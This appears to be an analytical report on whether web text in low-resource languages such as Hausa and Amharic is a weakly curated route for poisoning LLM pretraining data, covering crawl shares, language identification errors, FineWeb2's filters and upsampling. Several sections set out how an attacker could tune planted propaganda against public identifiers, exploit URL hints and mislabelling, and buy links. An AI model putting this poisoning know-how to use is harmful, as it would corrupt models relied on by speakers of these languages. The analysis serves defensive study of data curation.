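# Low-resource language web text as a weakly curated channel into frontier models

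## How web text in small languages reaches a model

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting, billions of times, how a given text continues. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which mainly uses text from the public web. Raw web pages make poor training material because they are full of menus, spam and copies of other pages, so developers put them through a curation pipeline, a sequence of automatic steps that turns crawled pages into a training corpus.

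Engineers tuned most of these steps on English and a handful of other large languages, while the web holds text in well over a thousand. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe *FineWeb2*, an open training dataset that covers every language they could find except English. They call the pipelines for large languages "well-tuned and battle-tested", but write that for small languages even recognising the language or splitting a sentence into words can be a major problem. If they are right, someone who wants to change a model's answers about a war or a politician might have more success publishing in Hausa than in English, because these steps would catch less of the text. Web text in small languages would then be a weakly curated channel into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

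### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers have not agreed on what "low-resource" means. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) cites papers that apply the term to Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Dutch, and criticizes people for using it as they please. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) finds that definitions in the literature mix four things: the finances and history of a language community, its human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic description, and how much say speakers have over the technology. The survey *NaijaNLP* (2025) counts more than 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource, and ties the label mainly to a shortage of translated sentence pairs. That definition suits people who build translation systems, but pretraining uses plain text, so there a low-resource language is better defined as one with little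 usable digital text, however many speakers it has.

*High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) questions calling a language low-resourced when millions of people speak and write it. But a language can have millions of speakers and relatively little web text. Penedo and colleagues count 428,373 documents in FineWeb2 for Amharic, an Ethiopian language with roughly 35 million native speakers. They count 3.0 million for Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, and 1.5 million for Latin, which has no native speakers. Gujarati, with some 65 million native speakers, has 2.1 million documents. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries, is not among the dataset's 80 largest languages. *AfriNLLB* (2026), a machine translation project, describes most African languages as low-resource despite their millions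 of native speakers.

Many more languages have far less text. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but only 203 of them have at least ten thousand documents, and about a third have a hundred or fewer.

### A Hausa page on its way into a corpus

Before a news article in Hausa on a small Nigerian website can reach a model through web text, a crawler has to collect it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008 and offers the archive for free, publishes a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Its crawler gives priority to sites close to the core of the web's link structure, so an article on a site that few others link to is less likely to be collected. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) describes an attempt to widen the coverage. Volunteers began proposing web addresses in languages other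 than English in October 2024, and a year later 67 people had supplied more than 4,700. The post also asked native speakers of certain languages to check the quality of the proposed links.

If the crawler fetches the article, software then strips out the page's code and menus and keeps the running text. Before this step, FineWeb2's pipeline drops adult sites by comparing web addresses with a blocklist.

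Language identification then assigns the text a label, such as "Hausa", and a confidence score, and the pipeline discards documents whose score is too low. If the classifier has no label for a language, that language cannot have its own corpus, because the pipeline either discards its pages or labels them as another language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common tools on web text and found this step less reliable than its reputation suggests.

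Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical documents. If forty sites have republished the article with small changes, a matching program groups the versions and the pipeline keeps one. Most developers leave this step until last because it takes a lot of computation, but the order of the middle steps varies between pipelines. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering so that they could compare filters cleanly.

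A quality filter removes pages that look unhelpful for training. Some developers train a classifier to do this. FineWeb2 uses rules, none of which check whether the article is true. The Hausa article must have at least 50 words, contain at least two of the most common words in Hausa, and stay within limits on repetition and punctuation. The pipeline adjusts some of these limits for each language.

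Many pipelines also run a toxicity classifier, which is a model or word list that flags abusive, hateful or sexual text. Penedo and colleagues describe no such step beyond the blocklist of adult sites.

Developers then combine the remaining text into a mixture, setting how often the model will see each document and each language during training. They commonly upsample small languages, which means showing them more often than their natural share. FineWeb2's recipe repeats some documents up to ten times. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trained existing models further on African languages, capped English, French, Portuguese and Arabic at about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each and gave Amharic the same budget of 1.07 billion. Its three source corpora together held only 989 million Amharic tokens, so the mixture used all of them and then repeated some.

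Upsampling matters a good deal for poisoning because it is the one step that can make a bad page in a small language count for more than a bad page in English. But *AfriqueLLM* is a regional project with an unusually even mix of languages, and a frontier laboratory has much less reason to give Amharic and English equal shares of the training data.

### How the crawl divides among languages

English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. About 18% of the world's people speak it. The other large shares are these:

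| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|
| Russian | 6.5% |
| German | 5.7% |
| Japanese | 5.6% |
| Chinese | 5.6% |
| French | 4.4% |
| Spanish | 4.4% |
| Arabic | 0.7% |

English and the first six languages in the table make up about three quarters of the archive. Even Arabic, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, makes up less than one percent.

Gujarati accounts for 0.0127% of pages and Amharic for 0.0046% in Common Crawl's August 2026 statistics, as copied in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that would be about 270,000 pages of Gujarati and 100,000 of Amharic. Keenable's report is automatically generated and gives no source for most of the speaker counts behind its headline. Even if it miscopied a digit of the page shares, the order of magnitude fits the small Amharic corpus in FineWeb2.

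*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of African languages at under 0.5% of documents in FineWeb2, a dataset that already excludes English. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and those that appear in the dataset are represented very unevenly, with Moroccan Arabic, Afrikaans and Swahili among the best represented.

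All these shares warrant some caution. Common Crawl counts each page under the main language detected by CLD2, a program that knows 160 languages. Text in any other language is either left uncounted or counted as a related language. The crawl also covers only part of the web and favours well-linked sites. OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that English accounts for only about 20% of all web pages as of April 2026, half its share of the crawl, though this estimate relies on other estimates. The crawl's composition is more useful for understanding training data, since a model can learn only from pages that somebody collected.

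### What the laboratories disclose

Common Crawl's role in training early language models is well documented. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

Later disclosures are patchier. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave the multilingual part of the pretraining mixture as 8% of some 15 trillion tokens. That is more than a trillion tokens, but the figure does not show how much of it, if any, was Hausa or Amharic. By contrast, Swiss public institutions released a fully open model, Apertus, in 2025. Its developers reported training data in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the mixture in languages other than English, five times the share in Llama 3. Outsiders do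 not know the share for current frontier models.

The leading laboratories publish little about their filters, and they do not depend on Common Crawl for pages. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Developers also train on text that did not come from web pages. Wilson and colleagues note that around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion pretraining tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic, meaning produced by other AI models. Open pipelines such as FineWeb2 therefore have to stand in for closed ones, which may handle small languages better or worse. A rich laboratory can pay native speakers to check its Hausa data, or it can decide that Hausa is not worth the trouble. Penedo and colleagues observe that commercial model development often targets only the large languages.

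Azime and colleagues compared models on a set of tests in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0, and Google's open model Gemma 3 averaged 52.6. They suggest that companies with closed models may have better or more extensive data, but say the reasons are unclear. Both models date from 2025, and a difference in size could explain the whole gap. The results are therefore only weak, indirect evidence that the laboratories' filters for African languages are good.

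### Noise, bias and poisoning

Discussions of bad data in small languages tend to conflate three things. One is noise, which is broken or misplaced text, such as English menu items in a Hausa corpus. It makes a model worse at Hausa and benefits nobody.

Web text can bias a model without anyone intending it. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's language corpora, more than half of the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Missionaries translated scripture into hundreds of languages, and many of those languages have little else online. A model that learns such a language largely from scripture may well get a skewed picture of how people use it.

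Poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be a general bias on some topic or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Whether web text counts as poisoning depends on the publisher's intent, which is hard for a filter to judge from the text alone. A government that scripts news for its own citizens is not poisoning a model, even if a crawler collects every article. It would be if it published the same articles so that crawlers would find them, though the effect on the model could be identical. The two kinds of publisher will respond differently to a filter, because a propagandist who writes for models has a reason to rewrite whatever the filter removes. Since text alone doesn't reveal intent, an audit that finds a corpus full of junk is good evidence about the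 filters but no evidence about attackers.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot that repeats a false story in Hausa may have learned it in pretraining or just found it through a web search. The search route, called retrieval, bypasses the curation pipeline. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon if the search engine ranks it high enough, and it stops having an effect once the search engine drops it. Text enters pretraining data only if it is online when the crawler visits and passes every step of the pipeline, but what the model learns from it lasts until developers retrain or replace the model.

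Tests of chatbots often fail to separate what a model finds through search from what it learned in training. If an answer links to a propaganda site, that shows a weakness in search, not that anyone has poisoned the training data. Some hostile text makes sense only for retrieval. For example, Common Crawl examined 584,107 files that website owners had written for language models to read and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model as it processes the page.

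### Five premises

The idea of a weakly curated channel sounds like a single claim, but it needs five things to be true:

1. The filters work worse in small languages than in large ones.
2. Hostile text therefore gets into training data more easily in small languages.
3. Once it is in, the text changes how the model behaves.
4. Placing the text is cheap.
5. Finding it afterwards is hard.

Showing that the filters are bad does not prove the rest of the list. A filter can fail by removing too much, in which case the attacker's Hausa article disappears along with everyone else's. Filters designed to catch spam and broken text also do little to stop a fluent lie in any language. If well-written propaganda already passes the filters in English, the gap between English and Hausa filtering may be real and still give the propagandist no advantage.

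Hostile text can also enter the training data and have no effect, because there is too little of it or because later training overrides it. It may also change only the model's answers in Hausa, which would harm people who use the model in Hausa but would not help an attacker targeting English readers. Any evidence about the effect of poisoned text therefore needs to include the language in which the effect appears.

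How hard it is for an attacker to plant text in a crawl depends on more than the size of a language's web. If a crawl holds about 100,000 Amharic pages, a few thousand new ones would make up a few percent of the total, but the same number would be a negligible share of the English pages. The crawler still has to find the new pages, and it favours sites that others link to, so an attacker may need to buy or build up links as well as write articles. Deduplication will also collapse the articles if they are too similar.

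Detection could be harder or easier in a small language than in a large one. Few people at a frontier laboratory can read Amharic, and automatic tools are presumably no better at auditing Amharic text than at filtering it. But a fluent reader could get through one of FineWeb2's hundred-document corpora in a day or two, whereas nobody will ever read all 699 million of its Russian documents.

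## Language identification and mislabelled text

After the crawler fetches the Hausa article and software extracts its text, the article needs a language label. Most later steps depend on this label. It determines which list of common words the quality filter uses, which other pages the deduplication program compares the article with, and how often the article appears in training.

Language identification can fail on web text in small languages, although many researchers have treated it as a solved problem. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of pages given a language's label that are in that language) with recall (the share of pages in that language that receive the label). Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, cite systems with average F1 scores above 90% on as many as 1,366 languages. When they ran a comparable system of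 their own on a web crawl, only about 5% of the resulting text for many small languages was in the right language.

### How an identifier assigns a label

Most pipelines use small, fast classifiers that work from character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. For instance, the word "essay" contains the three-letter runs "ess", "ssa" and "say". Some runs are much more common in one language than in another.

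Two widely used identifiers, GlotLID and OpenLID, follow a design called fastText, which *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes. The classifier stores a list of numbers for each word and n-gram from its training text. To label a page, it adds up the lists for the words and n-grams on the page, and a layer of weights turns the sum into one score per language. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, picks the language with the largest share, and gives that share as its confidence. Google's CLD3 also starts from n-grams but feeds them through a small neural network, and neither design uses the meaning of the text.

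Such a classifier always picks one of the languages it was trained on. Caswell and colleagues had trained their system to recognise Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in Cyrillic letters, so it labelled Kazakh and Kyrgyz pages in Arabic letters as Uyghur, and these pages made up most of its Uyghur corpus. An earlier version of OpenLID recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic, so HPLT 3.0, a large open corpus built with it, labelled Serbian in Latin letters as other languages. Fedorova and colleagues report that half of the corpus's Bosnian was really Serbian. The classifier also has to assign a language to broken text and computer code, and in HPLT 3.0 a lot of this was labelled as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. GlotLID and the newest OpenLID have separate labels for such noise.

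Developers put up with these weaknesses because the classifiers are cheap to run. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured GlotLID at about 3,100 text samples a second on a single Apple M4 Pro, a personal computer chip. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored an average F1 of 70.3 over 1,351 languages, against 90.0 for GlotLID. Newer general-purpose models may well have closed the gap, since GPT-5 dates from 2025 and GlotLID had trained on some of the same kinds of text as the tests contained, but they would still cost far more to run. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, estimate that one pass of a current language model over FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. At that rate, processing the dataset's five billion documents would cost roughly $2 million to $17 million, which a frontier laboratory could afford but most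 open projects could not.

### Learning rare languages from scripture

A classifier needs labelled text to learn to recognise a language. Wikipedia and news sites supply plenty of it for large languages, but beyond the first few hundred languages, the main source is religious text. One collection of Bible translations covers more than a thousand languages. A classifier may therefore have learned to recognise a language from Bible translations alone, without any everyday text such as sports reports.

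Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID tends to favour religious pages when it labels mixed web text. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which may partly explain why its corpora for so many languages consist mainly of pages from Bible and Wikipedia sites. The web may hold more secular text in these languages than the corpora suggest.

The shortage of text also makes testing difficult. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, but its training text for most of the rarer ones also came from the Bible. The score is therefore very weak evidence of its accuracy on a blog post.

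### How a small error rate ruins a small corpus

Even a very accurate identifier can produce a mostly mislabelled corpus when the language is rare. Suppose a crawl holds a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in language X. An identifier with 90% recall finds 9,000 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.01%, it also labels about 100,000 pages in other languages as X. The resulting corpus has about 109,000 pages, of which 9,000 are in X, so its precision is about 8%.

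Caswell and colleagues give the general formula, where *x* is the language's share of the crawl, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

On a test set in which half the pages are in X, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.99%. If X had Russian's 6.5% share of Common Crawl, precision would still be 99.8%. At X's actual share, reaching even 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of about one in a million. The assumed rate of 0.01% is not pessimistic. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID averaged 0.006% across 1,351 languages, while CLD3 averaged 1.4% across 76.

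False positives often come from a few related languages. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, call such languages "language cousins" and give the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. The problem is much worse for Nigerian Pidgin because it is related to English, which makes up two fifths of the crawl. Having its own script can protect a language from false positives, as it did for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, but it did not protect Cherokee because people use Cherokee letters to decorate English text.

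Other errors come from the n-grams themselves. Half of the Oromo corpus that Caswell and colleagues collected consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "essa" are among the most common letter sequences in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia. Most of their Chechen corpus was Russian typed with spaces between the letters. They also found that repeating an n-gram many times can make a page more likely to be mislabelled, which they compare to an adversarial example, an input built to fool a classifier.

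### What auditors found in published corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked five public datasets by hand. Their 51 volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, covered 205 corpora, each containing the text for one language in one dataset. For each corpus, a volunteer read a random sample of 100 lines, or every line if there were fewer, and marked each as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. The volunteers also flagged pornographic and offensive text. For languages that none of them spoke, they used dictionaries and web searches.

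At least 15 of the 205 corpora had no usable text, and in 87, less than half of the text was usable. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4, the dataset behind Google's mT5 model, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

The results depend heavily on the averaging method. The table shows three of the datasets. CCAligned contains sentences paired with their translations, while OSCAR and mC4 contain plain text of the kind developers use in pretraining.

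| Dataset | Correct lines, languages weighted equally | Correct lines, weighted by size | Pornographic lines, languages weighted equally | Pornographic lines, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 0.36% | 0.08% |

In mC4, 28% of lines are bad if every language counts equally, but only 7% are if languages are weighted by size. A developer who samples random lines from the whole dataset will mostly read English, Russian, Spanish and other large languages, and conclude that the data is good. Kreutzer and colleagues think this is why the problems had gone unreported.

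Whether pornographic text was more common in smaller or larger languages depended on the dataset. It made up more than 10% of the sample in 11 CCAligned languages, and in mC4 its average share was also higher when languages were weighted equally than when they were weighted by size. In OSCAR the average was higher when languages were weighted by size, so the larger languages had more of it.

These averages do not describe the datasets as a whole, because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora and on languages for which they could find speakers. The text is also old, since the Common Crawl data behind OSCAR dates from 2018 and CCAligned's ends in 2020.

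A newer audit, *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), suggests that the problem persists, at least for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The audit used the same method. Only 12% of its sample from HPLT 3.0 was usable, and 87% was in the wrong language or no language. Much of this 87% was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. The sample from CulturaX, another large open corpus, was all in Lombard, but 93% of it was boilerplate, almost entirely bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stations. Lombard has no standard spelling and several close relatives, so other small languages may fare better.

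Slovak has five million speakers and is closely related to Czech, which has many more, but it also has millions of web pages. Šuppa and colleagues searched FineWeb2 for Czech text labelled as Slovak. Their search rule flagged only 0.12% of the documents, though they don't know how much it missed.

### Scores on clean text and on web text

CommonLID, a test set that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released in January 2026, tests language identifiers directly on web text. More than 80 annotators, mostly language researchers working in languages they speak, marked up passages from Common Crawl and another web corpus, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages. The team then ran eight identifiers on these lines and on five other test sets. One of the five, FLORES+, is a standard test for language identifiers and consists of professionally translated sentences from Wikipedia and similar sites.

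| Identifier | F1 on FLORES+ | F1 on CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| fastText (version from Meta's NLLB translation project) | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |

Each score is an average over the languages the tool covers. GlotLID has the best score on the clean sentences but loses 28 points on web text, while CLD2, a much older program that covers far fewer languages, loses fewer than nine. GlotLID mislabelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an Uzbek page of birthday text messages as Hausa.

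The drop in GlotLID's score overstates the damage in a real pipeline. CommonLID consists of single lines averaging about 215 characters, while pipelines usually label whole documents, which give the classifier more text to work with. The two test sets also contain different languages, and the automatic matching of language codes can fail to credit nearly right answers, such as "Malay" for "Standard Malay".

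CommonLID also has a bias in the other direction, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find pages for the annotators. Languages such as Lingala are too rare on the web to find by reading random pages. A page that every existing tool fails to recognise is therefore very unlikely to be in CommonLID, so the true recall for rare languages is probably lower than the scores suggest.

The choice of language identification tool can matter more than any of this. In a test reported in *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026), GlotLID reached an F1 of 0.83 for Somali, while an older fastText model, used to build CulturaX, reached 0.14. The test had only 200 lines, 40 of them in Somali, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

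### FineWeb2's repairs

Most of the evidence so far is about language identifiers on their own, but pipelines can correct some of their mistakes. FineWeb2 does this in two ways.

It starts with the confidence score. The makers of mC4 dropped every page with a confidence below 70%, whatever the language. A single cutoff is a poor fit, because confidence runs lower in languages with close relatives. Penedo and colleagues instead computed one for each language from the median and the standard deviation (σ) of its confidence scores:

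threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}}

The confidence cutoff for each language is one standard deviation below the median, but never lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.9. The cutoff for Russian is 0.9, which removes less than 5% of the pages labelled Russian. Half of the pages labelled Swahili had a confidence below 0.19, so the formula gives the minimum of 0.3, which removes 64.2% of them. Small test models trained on the remaining pages scored 10.9% on a set of Swahili benchmarks, compared with 8.8% for models trained on everything. Most of the discarded pages were therefore probably of little use, though the benchmarks don't measure how many were real Swahili. The researchers tried a range of cutoffs in nine languages, and the formula's cutoff fell within the best range for seven.

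The other repair is a list of words typical of each language. To measure how typical a word is, the researchers divided its count in one language by its count in all languages, and they kept words that scored above 0.85. They treated a page as genuine if it contained at least one of these words. Very few pages failed in most of the 1,900 languages with such a list. But more than 10% of pages failed in about a third of the languages, and FineWeb2 applies the filter only to those. Penedo and colleagues write that false positives made up more than 90% of the data for some small languages closely related to a large one.

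Native speakers checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages. Gilaki is a language of northern Iran.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. It improved the Gilaki corpus a great deal, but nearly three quarters of what remained was still mislabelled. It barely helped for Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to the identifier's poor training data for that variety. If the audited sample is typical, most FineWeb2 documents labelled Moroccan Arabic are not in Moroccan Arabic, although it appears to be one of the best-represented African languages in the dataset.

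Stricter repairs discard more text that really is in the target language. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger identifier over the worst CCAligned corpora. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The HPLT 4.0 team kept a label only if OpenLID and GlotLID agreed on it. In a test by Fedorova and colleagues on parliamentary speeches, this rule raised precision for Serbian in Latin script from 95% to 98% but cut recall from 54% to 29%. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two tools never agreed on a correct label.

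### What mislabelling does for an attacker

Language identification clearly works worse for small languages than for large ones, which supports the first of the five premises. It typically fails by adding stray text from a larger language to a small corpus, or by discarding pages that belong there. These errors happen without an attacker and don't directly help one.

An attacker can adapt text to the filter, which ordinary writers have no reason to do. GlotLID and FineWeb2's word lists are public, so someone planting a story in Hausa could run each draft through them and rewrite it until it passed with high confidence, while legitimate pages that mix Hausa with English fell below the cutoff. For languages whose word lists are too strict, FineWeb2 also keeps a page it would otherwise remove if the web address contains a suitable hint. For Nigerian Pidgin, the hints include "naija" and ".ng",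 and anyone can put "naija" in a web address.

A page can get a high language-identification score without being honest or useful. In the Slovak part of FineWeb2, Šuppa and colleagues found a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents on free hosting services. It made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and its average language score was 0.98. The farm appears to be spam, and Slovak is not a particularly small language, but fluent propaganda would have passed language identification just as easily.

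The stray text dilutes an attack less than one might expect. If an attacker added 1,000 pages in language X to the worked example, 900 of them would be labelled correctly. Those 900 would make up less than 1% of the corpus labelled X, but about 9% of the text in it that is actually in X, which is what the model learns the language from.

A more unusual risk is that a wrong label sends a page to the wrong filters. Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online, ended up with two terabytes of text after language identification, a tenth of the size of the finished dataset. Most of it was English and German. The quality filter's check for common Dagbani words should have removed nearly all of this text, but it removed very little because the word list was full of English words. Penedo and colleagues had compiled the list automatically from the Dagbani Wikipedia,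 where many articles are untranslated copies from the English one. After they cleaned the source and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text. They noticed the problem because the corpus was implausibly large, and a few thousand misplaced pages would have been much easier to miss. Many other languages also had English words in their lists.

In principle, an attacker could exploit mislabelling to reach English readers. An English page labelled as Dagbani bypasses the English filters, and FineWeb2 checks it for duplicates only against other pages with that label. If a developer then upsamples Dagbani, the model trains on the page more often than it would have if the page were in the English corpus. Repeated n-grams might get a page the wrong label, but a page repetitive enough to fool the identifier is likely to exceed the limits on repetition. FineWeb2 also sets aside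 any page that looks at least 65% English before GlotLID runs. None of these audits looked for such an attack, and anyone who wants to influence a model's English answers can simply publish ordinary English pages.

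## Quality filters and duplicate removal outside the large languages

Once the Hausa article has a language label, it still has to pass quality filtering and deduplication. Developers designed both steps for English, where they can easily check the results, and later adapted them to other languages.

### Rules set on English

Many pipelines start from counting rules that DeepMind researchers wrote in 2021 for Gopher, a mostly English model. A page has to contain a few stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), because menus, product codes and gibberish contain hardly any. Its average word length has to be plausible, and it can't repeat the same lines or phrases too often. FineWeb, the English dataset that preceded FineWeb2, added a punctuation rule, since a page on which few lines end with a full stop is probably a list.

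Thresholds that suit English can work badly for other languages. Gopher's rules require an average word length of three to ten characters, but most Chinese words have one or two, so the lower limit would remove nearly all Chinese prose and the upper limit would remove almost nothing. Thai writers don't normally end a sentence with a full stop, so the punctuation rule would remove most Thai text. A minimum word count is also stricter in some languages than in others. Turkish expresses "from your houses" in one word, "evlerinizden", so a Turkish text needs more content than an English one to reach FineWeb2's minimum of 50 words.

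Penedo and colleagues sorted the filtering rules into three groups and tried the English thresholds on other languages. They rejected any set of thresholds that removed nothing, or in which a single rule removed more than 75% of the text in some language. The English thresholds failed this check in two of the three groups.

### How FineWeb2 adapts the thresholds

For FineWeb2 they calculated new thresholds from the statistics of each language's own text. They compared four methods:

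- If the English threshold lies a certain number of standard deviations from the English average, put the new threshold equally far from the new language's average.
- Choose the threshold that removes the same fraction of text as the English threshold removes in English.
- Choose the threshold that removes the most extreme 10% of a reference corpus.
- Scale the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

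They calculated the statistics on Wikipedia and, separately, on Common Crawl text. They then trained 207 small models on 29 billion tokens each, one for every workable combination of rules, method, reference text and test language. They ranked the models in each language by their benchmark scores, with lower ranks being better.

| Group of rules | Average rank, no filter | Average rank, English thresholds | Average rank, best method | Text removed by best method |
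|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and line length | 7.0 of 8 | ruled out | 3.0 of 8 | 40% |
| Word length and non-alphabetic words | 6.3 of 8 | ruled out | 3.2 of 8 | 47% |
| Repetition | 6.2 of 7 | 4.2 of 7 | 2.2 of 7 | 26% |

Adapted thresholds clearly beat both English thresholds and no filter. But the model without a filter did not always come last, so in some languages at least one filter was worse than none. A different method won in each group, sometimes narrowly. In the first group the runner-up had an average rank of 3.6, and each option was trained only once per language, so a different set of test languages might well have produced a different winner.

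Some rules are the same in every language, such as requiring at least two stop words, at most 100,000 words and at most 10% of characters in duplicate lines.

### What nine test languages leave open

The nine test languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish, of which Penedo and colleagues class only Swahili and Telugu as low-resource. They checked the finished pipeline on five more languages, all with plenty of text: German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages, though in some of them a dataset that specialists had built by hand for that language alone did better still.

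For more than 1,850 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, the project team never tested the filtering thresholds by training a model. In most cases they couldn't have, because there are no benchmarks and too little text. The thresholds for Hausa are therefore extrapolated, mainly from Swahili and Telugu.

The reference text is another weakness. For a language without a Wikipedia, the pipeline takes most of its statistics from GlotLID's training text, which for rare languages is largely scripture. The thresholds therefore fit Bible verses, and a football report full of names and numbers could fall outside them. This may be another reason religious pages dominate so many of the finished corpora. A Wikipedia can also be a poor reference, as the English words in the Dagbani stop-word list showed. Even the corrected Dagbani list includes "o", "di" and "ti", which are also common words in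 Italian, so a mislabelled Italian page would pass the stop-word filter.

These rules do little to stop propaganda, since any competently written news article passes them. The Slovak content farm also passed all of them. In a small language, badly set thresholds mostly affect how much spam gets in and how much legitimate text is lost.

### Selecting pages with a trained classifier

Developers of English datasets have moved on to classifiers that score every page, and they often keep only the top tenth. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, extended this approach to 20 languages. Their method has five steps:

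1. Collect up to 80,000 examples of good text in the language, such as exam questions, answers to users' requests and chatbot conversations.
2. Add an equal number of random pages from FineWeb2 as examples of ordinary text.
3. Use a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, to turn the first 512 tokens of each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that roughly captures its content and style.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.
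5. Score every page in the corpus and keep the best, usually the top 10%.

A small model trained on the selected text needed as little as 15% of the training to match the general-knowledge score of one trained on ordinary FineWeb2 text. The 20 languages include Danish, Greek and Hungarian but no smaller ones. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 because the number of documents per language drops quickly after that, and a strict filter would leave too little text to train on.

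They had to make the same compromise in Arabic, where they kept 56% of the text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) kept only 10% or 20% of the Arabic text and repeated it to make up the volume, but the resulting models were slightly worse. Strict selection may therefore be impractical for small languages, even with a perfect classifier.

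Training a separate quality classifier for each language may not be necessary. Turki and colleagues trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French text. Its ranking of French pages correlated strongly (0.88) with that of a classifier trained on French. Models trained on the text it selected averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% for unselected text. A different random starting point alone moved French scores by 0.8 points, so the difference between the two classifiers is not meaningful. Their similar results are encouraging for languages without good examples to train on, but the group tested only French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, and the gain in Arabic was also close to the noise.

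For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues had 15 people rate the educational value of 511 English web pages from 0 to 5, and translated the pages into 35 European languages. They used these ratings to find the three language models whose scores were closest to the human ones, had those models rate 14 million documents, and trained small, fast scorers to reproduce the models' ratings. The scorers were noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model they relied on was trained on little text in those languages. They could do worse on real Irish web text than they did in the test, because the test pages were clean translations from English.

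*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest attempt so far. The team translated about five million pages in 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original text. The translation took only about 750 hours on one high-end chip, so computing time is not the obstacle. With one-billion-parameter models in English and 20 other large languages, the average benchmark score rose from 38.5% to 41.4%.

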